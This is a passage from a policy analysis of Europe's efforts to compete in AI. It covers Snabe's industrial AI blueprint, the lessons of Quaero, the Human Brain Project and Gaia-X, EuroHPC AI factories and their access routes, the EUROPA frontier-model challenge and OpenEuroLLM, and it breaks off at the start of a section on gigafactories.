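On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a blueprint for using AI in industry. He had planned a conventional report for March 2027 but decided that AI was moving too fast to wait, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). Snabe thinks Europe is far behind the United States and China in developing AI but can still gain a great deal from using it. He gives Europe 12 to 18 months to build momentum, whereas Airbus took 33 years to overtake Boeing in annual deliveries.

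Snabe recommends raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing from under 5% to 15% by 2030. The world total is growing, so Europe's capacity would have to much more than triple. If the total grew tenfold, Europe's would have to grow at least thirtyfold. He also wants a European chip design house, European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity, and a rollout of AI in six sectors, including health and transport. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) adds simpler rules and faster certification to the list.

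The blueprint is non-binding, so neither the Commission nor any government has to pay for it (The News International, *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race*, 2026). Snabe's recommendations include European language models, but he does not seem to prioritise matching the best in the world. *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he had advised the commissioners to use AI to raise productivity and not to chase American and Chinese models.

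Snabe's advice makes sense if European companies can keep buying access to the best foreign models, because they would get most of the productivity gains without paying for the training. If the United States restricted that access, a factory that depended on an American model would have to switch to a weaker one. Two days after receiving the blueprint, von der Leyen said at a Paris summit that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year.

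### The eight-company pledges

At that summit, on 2 December, eight companies pledged to speed up AI development in Europe, as Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026) reported. They were the seven from the May statement and BMW. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes several of their projects:

| Companies | Project | Frontier training? |
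|---|---|---|
| Mistral and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines | Computing capacity in Europe for "cutting-edge AI models" | Possible, depending on its size |
| BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML | Centres to design AI chips for cars, aircraft and robots | No |
| Airbus and Mistral | AI to help develop low-emission aircraft | No |
| BMW, Mistral and Siemens | Models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulation | No, specialised models |

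The companies still have to develop the projects over the coming months and have not settled the funding or the details (Kitson, 2026, *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*). The most specific plan is Snabe's proposal for chip design, which is to be privately funded, with the first designs due by 2028.

The French presidency estimated that the projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. This is the host's upper estimate for projects without budgets, and it covers what industry might gain from AI, not what a model developer might earn. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion, or roughly €100 million each, which is reasonable for an industrial project but a small fraction of the cost of frontier development.

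The Élysée also published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), an appeal that covers the industrial projects and the conditions for their success. It does not entitle anyone to money or computing. EFAI, a separate scheme, began on the same day.

The Commission is preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in companies working on AI, chips or space connectivity. This approach is closer to the public risk-sharing behind Airbus.

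### Competition law and the danger of picking winners

The seven chief executives asked the EU to reform its competition and merger rules so that companies could combine and compete globally. France has wanted this for years. In February 2019 the Commission blocked a merger between the train businesses of Siemens and the French company Alstom because it expected the merger to raise prices. Le Maire had supported the merger, and when he announced the Airbus of AI later that year, he spoke of reforming "the European dogma".

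Merger law is probably a minor obstacle to a joint AI developer. The Commission blocks mergers that would significantly reduce competition, and combining European model developers would rarely do so because their market shares are so small. Looser rules could matter far more to Ericsson and Nokia, which are direct rivals in mobile network equipment.

A purchasing alliance might face more difficulty under EU competition law, which permits joint purchasing and research within limits. Carmakers that bought AI together or pooled their data could learn about one another's costs and plans, and an exclusive deal with one developer would shut out other European start-ups. An alliance could reduce these risks by keeping its members' data separate and reopening its contracts to competition every year or two.

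Subsidies also need permission under EU law. The usual route for a supply chain is an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), which lets several governments give companies funding that would otherwise be restricted. French and German executives submitted proposals for an AI project of this type to their governments in April 2026. According to the German research organisation Fraunhofer, the executives based the proposals on the needs of industries such as farming and food production.

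The older objection is that officials are bad at choosing which companies to support. Tan and colleagues cite Northvolt, the bankrupt Swedish battery maker, as a project driven more by politics than by commercial sense. It was the best-known company in the Battery Alliance that Le Maire and Altmaier wanted to copy. Even a company that succeeds may not stay European. The American chipmaker AMD bought Finland's Silo AI for $665 million in 2024, after Silo used a supercomputer that the EU and Finland helped fund. Governments with shares in a company might be able to prevent such a sale.

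Companies may also influence the choice. Snabe was chairman of Siemens when the Commission appointed him, and Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that critics objected to the conflict of interest. Stan (2026) noted in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that Siemens had helped to weaken the AI Act only weeks before. Siemens is now a partner in the chip design project that Snabe proposed. The project may still be good, and private funding limits the risk to taxpayers, but any public subsidy would need an independent assessment.

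Support for Airbus also led to a trade dispute with the United States, which challenged European loans to the company at the World Trade Organization in 2004. In 2019 the United States won the right to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. A subsidised AI company could provoke a similar dispute. Coyle noted in Social Europe that the Trump administration had already tied future trade agreements to the EU's digital rules and taxes.

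Tan and colleagues answer the "picking winners" objection by proposing clear milestones and a plan to close the company if it fails. They also want stable, long-term support, and cite delays to the Galileo satellite system as a warning of what happens without it. These demands conflict, because a company that governments can easily close will struggle to raise private money or recruit good researchers. Airbus lost money for years before it became a serious rival to Boeing, and strict milestones might have ended it. The conflict is somewhat easier to manage in AI, because governments can compare a new model with its competitors within weeks of its release. They could therefore guarantee funding for two or three generations of models and then decide whether to continue.

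## What happened to Quaero, the Human Brain Project and Gaia-X

France and Germany tried to build a technology champion together fourteen years before their economy ministers called for an Airbus of AI. In April 2005 President Jacques Chirac and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder announced Quaero (Latin for "I seek"), which some people nicknamed the "digital Airbus". The Human Brain Project, which began in 2013, was more like the proposed public laboratory, because scientists from many countries shared EU money to pursue one very ambitious goal. Gaia-X began in 2019 as a joint attempt to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies, which rent out computing and data storage over the internet.

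### Quaero and Theseus

Chirac hailed Quaero as Europe's answer to Google and Yahoo, but the companies involved wanted to develop software for searching sound, pictures and video in many languages, mostly for professional customers. François Bourdoncle, who ran Exalead, a Paris search company in the consortium, said that Chirac "doesn't even know what a mouse is". After talking to Bourdoncle, Battelle Media (2006) concluded that Quaero would not compete with Google.

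Nobody had settled the cost either. Early estimates ran from €250 million to as much as €2 billion over five years.

Germany left Quaero in December 2006. A spokesman for its economics ministry said the joint consortium was over but declined to say why (Winkler, *Taking on Google*, 2006). Other accounts give different reasons. According to Mail & Guardian's *Germans snub France and quit rival to Google* (2007), the ministry doubted that Quaero could ever challenge Google. DW's *I Search, Therefore I Am* (2008) says the two sides disagreed over the product, with the Germans wanting to search text and the French multimedia. Buziaulane's *BPN 1035 EC authorises aid QUAERO* (2008), a blog post, says the managers from the French electronics group Thomson and the German media group Bertelsmann could not work together. The German programme's website said the two sides had separated at France's request.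 These accounts are mostly compatible. The partners had agreed to compete with Google before agreeing on what to build, and neither government had much reason to pay for the other's idea.

Germany funded Theseus, a research programme on searching data by meaning and on other internet services, rather than trying to build a search engine. The Commission allowed Germany to give Theseus €120 million, according to CORDIS's *EU clears state aid for German multimedia search engine project*, and DW's *Competition for Google?* mentions another €90 million. Large companies such as SAP and Siemens received the first grants and were to prepare the ground for smaller firms, according to Science|Business' *Germany gets EU go ahead for Internet project*.

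In March 2008 the European Commission (2008) approved €99 million of French aid towards Quaero's five-year cost of €199 million. Quaero by then had 23 partners, led by Thomson. Together the two national programmes cost about €410 million, close to the €400 million that the Mail & Guardian had reported for the joint programme. The split therefore didn't save much money, and it left each country with a programme half the size.

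EU law generally allows research subsidies only where companies would not do the work without them. According to DW, the Commission thought Quaero met this condition because of "divergent interests within the consortium" and doubts about the project's chances of success.

Thomson coordinated the programme and, together with France Télécom, received €38 million of the €99 million. Opinions Libres' *Les faux semblants de Quaero* (2008), a French critique, argues that Quaero was a set of state research grants rather than a project, and that each recipient could choose whether to turn its results into products. Only two of the five areas of work were likely to reach ordinary internet users. The others included managing film archives and digitising libraries. Quaero had no public website for three years, and an American marketing company already owned quaero.com.

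Opinions Libres would have preferred the government to buy products from start-ups instead of giving grants to large companies. This would at least have given the start-ups a customer, but it would probably not have created a rival to Google. Google spent about $2.1 billion on research and development in 2007, when Quaero's planned budget was about €40 million a year. Microsoft had also spent billions on search by then and was still losing ground.

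Quaero's research was respectable. Each year France's defence procurement agency tested translation systems from the programme's universities and companies, as *Advances on spoken language translation in the Quaero program* describes. *The 2013 KIT Quaero Speech-to-Text System for French*, by Winebarger, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a system built for the 2013 tests. It combined six speech recognisers, some of which used deep neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. Quaero ended in December 2013. Exalead's public search site has also closed, and Exalead's owner, Dassault Systèmes, has merged the business into another product line.

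Theseus ended in much the same way. At a congress in February 2012, five years after the first grants, its researchers presented prototypes and pilot applications, and a panel was still discussing how business and science could make lasting use of them.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project was one of the first two EU "flagships", large research projects that CLAIRE later used as its unit of cost. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram of the Swiss university EPFL, had been building detailed computer models of brain tissue since 2005. The grant proposal promised to provide shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The goal became simpler in public, and Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* describes it as simulating an entire human brain on a supercomputer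 by 2023.

The Human Brain Project's planned budget was about €1 billion over ten years. The official evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), put EU funding at €607 million. The project's own *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) gave the same total but said it included contributions from partners. If it did, the EU paid less than €607 million, and the project as a whole fell about 40% short of its planned budget.

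Many neuroscientists thought nobody yet knew enough about the brain to simulate it. They also objected to how Markram and a small executive committee ran the project. In 2014 the leadership removed most research on cognition (how the brain produces thought and behaviour) from the core plan. That July several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission for a review of the project's science and governance, and for an independent steering committee.

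The project's board responded in September by starting mediation. A committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project reported in March 2015. (Pipa and colleagues date the report to March 2014, which must be a mistake, because the letter had not yet appeared.) The mediators found that Markram chaired all the bodies that made and carried out decisions. He also sat on the advisory boards he reported to. Scientists whose laboratories received the money were deciding how to divide it, and they had just cut out a group that disagreed with them.

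The mediators asked for fewer activities, with goals the project could reach in the time it had. They also wanted it to bring back cognitive research and open part of its budget to outside scientists through competitions. The board replaced the executive committee, and the project also made the scientific changes. Its six computing platforms gradually became one, called EBRAINS, and a non-profit association of the same name took over coordination from EPFL.

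The project never simulated a whole human brain, but by the end EBRAINS offered more than 1,000 datasets and 225 research programs. It had about 8,500 returning users at nearly 1,500 institutions. EBRAINS includes an atlas with more than 200 maps of brain areas. Researchers built a model that simulates an individual patient's epileptic seizures to help surgeons find where they start. The model was in a clinical trial when Pipa and colleagues finished their evaluation in July 2024. Outside researchers also gained access to SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two experimental computers whose circuits imitate nerve cells.

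Pipa and colleagues, five independent experts, judged the project a success. However, the Commission department that oversaw the project published their evaluation, and the department's head wrote an enthusiastic foreword. The experts also treated infrastructure as the project's specific objective, although it was only half of what the original proposal promised. The project did deliver that half. The experts admit that early quarrels kept the field partly divided for years.

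EBRAINS will depend on repeated grants to survive. The Commission gave it €38 million for 2024 to 2026, or roughly €13 million a year, compared with about €61 million a year for the Human Brain Project. The smaller sum may be enough, because keeping a database open costs far less than running a research programme.

### Gaia-X

Altmaier, the German economy minister, presented Gaia-X in October 2019, two months after the Airbus of AI. Its planners intended a federation in which existing providers would keep their own data centres and follow common rules. Many people understood it as something more ambitious, a European cloud that would compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which by then dominated cloud computing in Europe.

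In June 2020 Altmaier and Le Maire introduced the 22 founding organisations of Gaia-X. Some, such as Deutsche Telekom and France's OVHcloud, sold cloud services, while others, such as BMW and the French electricity company EDF, bought them. The sellers wanted customers to leave the American providers, but the buyers mostly wanted to move data easily between providers, including the American ones they already used. One founder, the trade association CISPE, had Amazon's cloud business as a member.

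The founders set up a non-profit association in Brussels to write the rules. By spring 2021 it had admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with China's Alibaba and Huawei. Only companies with headquarters in Europe could sit on the board, but the others could join the working groups that drafted technical standards.

There was a sensible case for admitting the largest cloud providers to Gaia-X, since rules for moving data between clouds are of little use if the clouds that hold most of the data don't follow them. But those providers also had the most to lose from rules that made it easy for customers to switch. In November 2021 the French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, announced that it would leave, though most of the large founders stayed. Scaleway's chief executive complained that disagreements inside the association had slowed it down and helped preserve the imbalance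 in the market. Several smaller European providers had already formed a separate alliance, EUCLIDIA.

The resulting rules work like a certification scheme. A provider publishes a description of its service in a standard format, including where it stores data and which country's law applies. An approved clearing house checks the description against the rules, and customers can then compare services. The highest of three labels is for providers under European control that can protect data from foreign governments. An American company can still earn a lower label, and customers are free to choose its service.

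Gaia-X never had a single budget for building anything. Members' fees paid for the association, and governments separately funded projects that would use its rules. Germany set aside about €190 million for these projects. The most successful offshoot is probably Catena-X, a network that carmakers and suppliers use to exchange data about parts. It opened in October 2023. The companies behind it, including BMW, had a use for it from the start because they already needed to trace parts and report emissions along their supply chains.

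The Gaia-X association was still operating in 2026 as a Belgian non-profit that provides rules and tools for sharing data. It has done a fair amount of work as a standards body, but it has not changed who sells cloud computing in Europe. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still had about 70% of the European market in 2025, and all European providers together had about 15%.

### Which of these mistakes could recur

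An unclear purpose harmed all three projects, and it is more dangerous for a laboratory than for a computing purchase. EuroHPC can specify the number of chips and hours in a contract and check whether a site delivers them. A laboratory told to develop "trustworthy" or "sovereign" AI has no comparable test, so each founding government can imagine a different result. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wants its laboratory to do both exploratory research and large-scale training. Unless the founders decide beforehand which takes priority when chips are short, the researchers will repeat the Human Brain Project's argument, which buying computing only postpones.

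The Human Brain Project also shows the danger of letting scientists govern the money they receive, because the people who know enough to judge a research plan often want funding for their own. A council like CERN's, or the board that CFG proposes, would be safer than the arrangement Markram had, because both answer to governments. The danger is greater in the company that Tan and colleagues propose, where national developers would share control while competing for the best work. In a computing purchase the bidders don't choose the winner, although the states that govern EuroHPC may want sites in their own countries.

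Conflicts between commercial partners are mainly a problem for an Airbus for AI. Thomson and Bertelsmann could not agree on one product, and Gaia-X's buyers and sellers wanted different markets. A public laboratory with its own staff has fewer such conflicts than a consortium whose members also sell competing products. Opposed interests need not prevent a computing purchase if the contract sets out each side's obligations. A gigafactory that rented chips to American cloud companies would raise much the same sovereignty question as Gaia-X, but the rental income might help pay for the site.

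Quaero failed commercially because no customer had committed to using its search technology, and its partners were free to ignore one another's results. Lacking a committed customer matters much less for a laboratory funded like CERN than for one that has to repay a loan, as CFG's might. The EU and the states will be the gigafactories' first customers, which is an improvement on both Quaero and Gaia-X. But public money is to cover at most about a third of the planned investment, so the operators will have to find other customers for most of the capacity.

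The older projects also spread their money thinly. The Human Brain Project involved 155 institutions, so even the full €607 million averages €3.9 million each over ten years. Quaero's aid averaged €4.3 million for each of its 23 partners. Such grants are far too small for one large training run, and each added partner makes it harder to concentrate the budget later. A laboratory that had to share its budget among all its member states in this way would probably produce many small models. Splitting a computing purchase among several sites is less harmful if each site is large enough for the work its users want to do.

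Defenders of these projects can reasonably point to useful results. EBRAINS and Catena-X have users, and Quaero funded research on speech and translation when these were still unfashionable uses for neural networks. These results are easy to share and did not have to beat a competitor's. The record is therefore more encouraging for shared computing, or for a laboratory that makes tools for other researchers, than for a laboratory that must match OpenAI.

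The three cases are also a poor sample. Critics tend to pick them because they disappointed, and a fairer list would include CERN, Airbus and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Microsoft was also failing against Google, so Quaero's failure is weak evidence against public projects in particular. The Human Brain Project aimed to simulate a brain, which nobody knew how to do, whereas several companies have already shown how to train a frontier model.

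None of the three had money on the scale of frontier AI either. Everything the Human Brain Project received in ten years would cover about a week of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The project's experience can't show whether Europe could build a competitive model with enough money, but it does show how long a publicly funded project can take to correct a bad start. Eight months passed between the open letter and the mediators' report, and the reorganisation took further time. That delay was tolerable for a brain atlas, but a laboratory trying to keep up with the frontier would have an outdated model by the end of such a dispute.

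## AI factories: how public supercomputer time is bought and given out

EuroHPC has ordered 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). They mostly served scientists until September 2023, when the Commission promised time on them to start-ups that wanted to train AI models.

### How EuroHPC buys a supercomputer

EuroHPC first invites computing centres to apply as hosts. Each applicant's government must promise to pay whatever the EU does not. EuroHPC's governing board, which represents the Commission and the Participating States, compares the applicants' experience, buildings and network connections, and the lifetime cost of the machine. Only EU countries can host, so a member such as Norway can help pay for a machine but can't host one. EuroHPC's 2021 founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, normally requires a country that wins one of the larger machines to wait five years before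 bidding for the next generation.

EuroHPC and the winning centre then sign a hosting agreement, which sets out the quality of service, the access rules and the method of counting hours. Every January the centre must send the board an audit report and data on how the previous year's computing time was used. EuroHPC holds a tender for the machine only after signing this agreement. The supplier installs the machine, which must pass an acceptance test, and the centre's staff run it.

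EuroHPC uses EU money to pay up to half the cost of buying and running its most powerful machines. The host country pays the rest, sometimes with partners, as at LUMI in Finland. The EU's share of the computing time is proportional to its share of the cost, so it cannot exceed 50%. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, will cost about €500 million to buy and operate, and the EU is paying half. Its roughly 24,000 AI chips could provide 210 million GPU-hours a year if they ran nonstop. EuroHPC can give out about 105 million GPU-hours, and German institutions give out the rest.

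EuroHPC owns such a machine for at least five years. It may then transfer the machine to the centre for its remaining value, sell it or scrap it.

### What turns a supercomputer into an AI factory

*Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2024) is the legal basis for AI factories. An AI factory needs a supercomputer designed mainly for AI, or an AI section of a general one, along with a data centre, special access for AI users and staff who can help them. An existing supercomputer host can apply to become an AI factory if its machine is powerful enough to train large general-purpose models. Start-ups and smaller companies must get dedicated access, and only projects for "trustworthy and ethical" AI are eligible. The factory does not have to build a model itself.

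The EU had 19 AI factories and 13 antennas at the start of December 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. The factories are in 16 countries, with two each in Germany, Spain and Poland. An antenna is a smaller national support centre whose users get remote access to a partner factory's supercomputer. Ireland, Belgium, Switzerland and the United Kingdom each have an antenna.

The number of factories says little about computing power, because most of it is in a few places. Ciccone (2025), in *BOOM*, a talk on training models across public supercomputers, gives chip counts for four of EuroHPC's main machines. An NVIDIA A100 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, and AMD's MI250X performs nearly 40% as many, which gives these rough equivalents:

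| Machine | Country | AI chips | Equivalent in H100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | 24,000 NVIDIA GH200 | 24,000 |
| LUMI | Finland | 12,000 AMD MI250X | 4,600 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 NVIDIA H100 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 14,000 NVIDIA A100 | 4,400 |

JUPITER has nearly two-thirds of the four machines' combined power. France's Alice Recoque will be EuroHPC's second machine of JUPITER's class. Several factories are also due to get new AI machines.

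In 2024 the Council of the European Union defined an AI-optimised supercomputer as one designed primarily for training "large scale, general-purpose" models. By January 2026 it had lowered its expectations. Its *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which created the legal basis for the gigafactories, describes even the most advanced AI factories as suitable for "mainly middle-range AI models". The next frontier models would need at least three to four times as many of the most advanced chips as the largest factories have. The Commission's proposal for the regulation, published by the Council, had put the largest factories at 25,000 chips.

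### A start-up applies for time

Suppose a Portuguese start-up wants to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's example, which needs about 53,000 hours on H100s. As a small company developing AI, it can choose among three routes:

| Route | Allocation | Longest duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small, for beginners and tests | 3 months | Access within 2 working days |
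| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | Approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 year | Competitive evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month |

The start-up would probably begin with Playground, which is open all year and involves no competition. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, the application is short and requests are handled in order of arrival. The start-up can use only one machine, and the page warns that some machines may be unavailable because of high demand. A few weeks would be enough for the start-up to find out whether its software runs properly.

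Fast Lane also works on a first-come, first-served basis but is meant for people who already know how to use a supercomputer, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. The maximum allocation equals about 23 chips running continuously for three months. Our start-up would need slightly more than that even with H100s and no failed experiments. On Leonardo's older chips it would need nearly 170,000 GPU-hours.

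The start-up's remaining option is Large Scale, where evaluators compare applications after each cut-off date. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* limits these allocations to one year. If its application succeeds, the start-up pays nothing for computing that might cost $80,000 to $160,000 on the commercial market, and the factory's engineers help it for free. According to EuroHPC JU's answers to applicants, the start-up must in return acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, help publicise the results and submit a final report.

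This arrangement is generous to small companies. Larger ones have to pay for commercial use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. A European developer that grew big enough to train a very large model would therefore probably outgrow the free industrial routes just as it began to need a lot of computing. These routes can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of the time.

Researchers, public bodies and companies in EU-funded projects have a separate route, which is also free. EuroHPC JU's *Big data, bigger compute, smarter radiology* describes how Radium, a European start-up, used this route to get time on Leonardo for medical imaging models. Applicants from science, industry and the public sector can try EuroHPC JU's Extreme Scale, but they must show that they need an extremely large allocation and are able to use it.

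The promised two and four working days cover only approval. Users then normally submit their jobs to a queue and wait for chips to become available. A job that needs hundreds of chips at once can wait much longer than one that needs four.

Demand seems high. An earlier contest for AI start-ups attracted 94 proposals for four awards, and in its 2026 regulation the Council cites "ever-growing demand" as a reason to let countries lend EuroHPC their unused time. But applications for free computing are weak evidence of results, and a busy machine may be doing work of little value. In 2026 EuroHPC was still looking for a project to develop common indicators of the factories' impact, according to a call published by CORDIS. Until the factories agree on such measures, comparisons between them will mostly reflect how each one counts its users.

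### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission had already used prizes to give AI developers EuroHPC time. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* describes the Large AI Grand Challenge, which opened to start-ups and other small companies in November 2023. According to LUMI, the four main winners shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo over a year. The average of 2 million hours each would be enough for a useful specialised model.

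On 13 February 2026, four weeks after the Council described AI factories as suitable mainly for middle-range models, the Commission invited applications to train a frontier model on them. It would choose only one project this time. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) asked for a model that would "outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of relevant tasks". This test is loose because a model could meet it by being the best at tasks involving Estonian legal texts, for example, even if it were well behind at everything else.

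Applicants to the Frontier AI Grand Challenge had to propose a model with at least 400 billion parameters and show that they had already developed models with more than 100 billion. They also needed expertise in all 24 official EU languages. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), a private company established and controlled in the EU had to lead, though universities could join. The winner would have to comply with the AI Act and publish the model's architecture and weights (its trained parameters).

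Parameter count is a poor measure of ambition here because the Commission also encouraged a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of the model's parts, called experts, process each token. Such a model can have a very large number of parameters and still take fairly little compute to train. A minimum amount of training compute, or a minimum score on difficult tests, would have been a clearer standard for applicants.

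The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. If that means 2.5% of the four machines in the table, it is equivalent to about 940 H100s running all year, or 8.2 million GPU-hours, which would fill JUPITER for two weeks. EuroHPC's smaller machines would add a little. If the 2.5% applies only to the EU's share of the time, the prize would be about half as large.

Domyn (2026) nevertheless called it one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU had ever granted. The claim is plausible. The allocation would be worth roughly three times what the four start-ups shared, because their 8 million hours were on slower chips.

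### EUROPA

Applicants had two months, until 13 April, to submit proposals. The Commission planned to name the winner in May but did so on 19 June. It chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, a Milan company founded in 2016 as iGenius, sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. Its partners are two German research institutes, Fraunhofer IAIS and Fraunhofer IIS. EUROPA has three members, far fewer than the Human Brain Project had.

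Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised to release the model within a year, train it from scratch instead of adapting an existing one, and make it reproducible (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*, Reuters). Making it reproducible goes further than the contest's rules require. Other researchers can't reproduce a model from its weights alone, and need its training data and code as well. Domyn planned to collect data from governments and other institutions, which may let it train on their documents but not let it publish them.

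The 24-language requirement gives EUROPA a purpose that a smaller copy of an American model would lack. It also makes EUROPA harder to build, because the web contains far more English than Maltese or Irish. Developers can reuse the available text, translate text from other languages or generate text with other models, but each method can copy errors into the new model. A test version of EUROPA has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A large vocabulary lets a model represent words in many languages without breaking them into too many fragments.

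Reuters listed Abu Dhabi's technology group G42 among Domyn's backers. The contest's rules restrict foreign control, so a minority foreign investor would not disqualify a company. Domyn also raised about $1.1 billion in August to expand Colosseum, its supercomputer in southern Italy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*). It borrowed about 90% of that, so Colosseum will need to earn money from customers, which limits how much of the machine Domyn can spare for an open model.

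By late October the consortium was planning a model with about 500 billion parameters for release in 2027, according to a report in Taiwan, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). Domyn had just released Domyn Edge, a model with 4 billion parameters that it trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, so its staff have recent experience of a long training run on a EuroHPC machine.

*Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026), written by engineers in the EUROPA consortium, describes tests on JUPITER with a 952-billion-parameter model. The model has 384 experts per layer and uses eight of them on each token, so only 32.8 billion parameters are active at a time. This configuration was for experiments, and the final model may be smaller.

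One copy of the test model is too large for a single chip, so the engineers spread it over 384 chips. At first, each chip processed 90 tokens per second, less than 2% of its peak by the compute formula. After a series of changes, each processed about 1,300 tokens per second, or roughly 26% of peak. The true share is somewhat higher because the formula undercounts the computation for long texts. This puts JUPITER within the normal range for training language models, even though its designers did not build it for that purpose.

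At that speed, 8.2 million GPU-hours would train the test model on about 38 trillion tokens. This is a respectable amount of data, but the run would use only about a fifth of the computing Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, because so few of the test model's parameters are active. It would also leave nothing for failed runs, experiments or the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. If EUROPA spends three-quarters of its allocation on those, a share that the companies in Denain and Wu's study typically matched or exceeded, the main run would be limited to fewer than 10 trillion tokens.

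Sharka told Reuters that Europe already has what it needs in EuroHPC, because training a frontier model takes far less computing than serving hundreds of millions of users. He is right that EUROPA doesn't need to pay for a global chatbot. But he leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and he counts all of EuroHPC rather than a 2.5% share.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, another EU-funded project, is a less ambitious example of what the factories can do. It began in February 2025 with a budget of about €37 million and 20 partners, including universities, companies and computing centres. It is developing a series of open models for European languages.

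On 2 December 2026 the project announced Prelude 9B, its first official model, which has about nine billion parameters and handles only text. It is a base model, so users must train it further before it works well as an assistant. The project published the model's weights, code, training logs and earlier versions saved during training, as GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reported. It also released the data for the main training phase and is preparing the rest. Researchers can study how the model changed during training, which few commercial developers allow.

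The project is also training a 32-billion-parameter model. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* follows one engineer who works on machines in several countries, including at Kajaani, Barcelona, Bologna and Jülich. Using several machines gives the project more computing time than any one centre might grant it. But LUMI, the Kajaani machine, has AMD chips and the others have NVIDIA's, so the engineers have to adapt and test their software for both.

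EUROPA's minimum of 400 billion parameters is more than 40 times Prelude's size, but the difference in computing is smaller because Prelude uses all its parameters on every token. OpenEuroLLM is the better investment if the EU mainly wants universities to understand how models learn. Only EUROPA is attempting a general-purpose model large enough for companies to choose over a good Chinese open model, and it has not released one yet.

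### Why large training runs fit badly

EuroHPC could give EUROPA more than 2.5%, but its own rules would soon limit the increase. The EU's half of JUPITER is about 12,000 chips, while Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3.1 405B. A run of that size would require Germany to give up part of its half. It would also stop most other work on a machine that, according to Simpson, hundreds of projects share. Some of those projects belong to climate scientists and physicists, who had access to the machine first and whose governments paid for it partly on their behalf.

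The Council's 2026 regulation lets countries give EuroHPC unclaimed hours on their AI factories. EuroHPC is to use these hours mainly for start-ups and small companies. This will shorten the queue for our Portuguese applicant, but it won't provide 16,000 chips in one place for months.

A one-year allocation is long enough for one training run but not for a developer's whole cycle of experiments, training, testing and starting again. EUROPA can't count on a second year, so it can't safely hire people or plan a successor on the basis of public computing. A team without its own machine may also have to rush into its final run before the allocation expires, even if another month of experiments would produce a better model.

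JUPITER's hardware causes further delays. Each of its GH200 chips combines a graphics processor with an ordinary processor, and the link between the two is 36 times faster than the network link to other groups of chips. That suits many scientific programs, but a trillion-parameter model has to send data across the network constantly. NVIDIA sells the GH200 with up to 480 gigabytes of memory for the ordinary processor, but JUPITER's chips have only 120. To reach a normal speed, EUROPA's engineers had to reduce the network traffic and move intermediate results between the two processors' memories.

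Good engineers can solve these problems, and other teams can now reuse much of the solution. Swiss researchers had already trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on Alps, a scientific supercomputer with about 10,000 GH200s. Neither case removes the limit on how much of a supercomputer one project can use.

The purchasing cycle is harder to work around. EuroHPC keeps a large machine for at least five years, and the host country usually waits as long before bidding for another. Machines can be upgraded, but Leonardo's A100s belong to a chip generation that NVIDIA introduced in 2020. A frontier developer would have moved its largest training runs to newer chips long ago.

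Under the 2024 regulation, AI factories are primarily for developing and testing AI and for scientific work, so a company that attracts millions of users has to run its model for them on other computers. The legal definition of gigafactories covers the whole life of a very large model, including large-scale inference.

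## AI gigafactories: how the tender works

Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. They were part of InvestAI, a programme through which the Commission hoped to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment. It wanted €20 billion of that for gigafactories and planned four at first, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips.

### From a fund to a purchase

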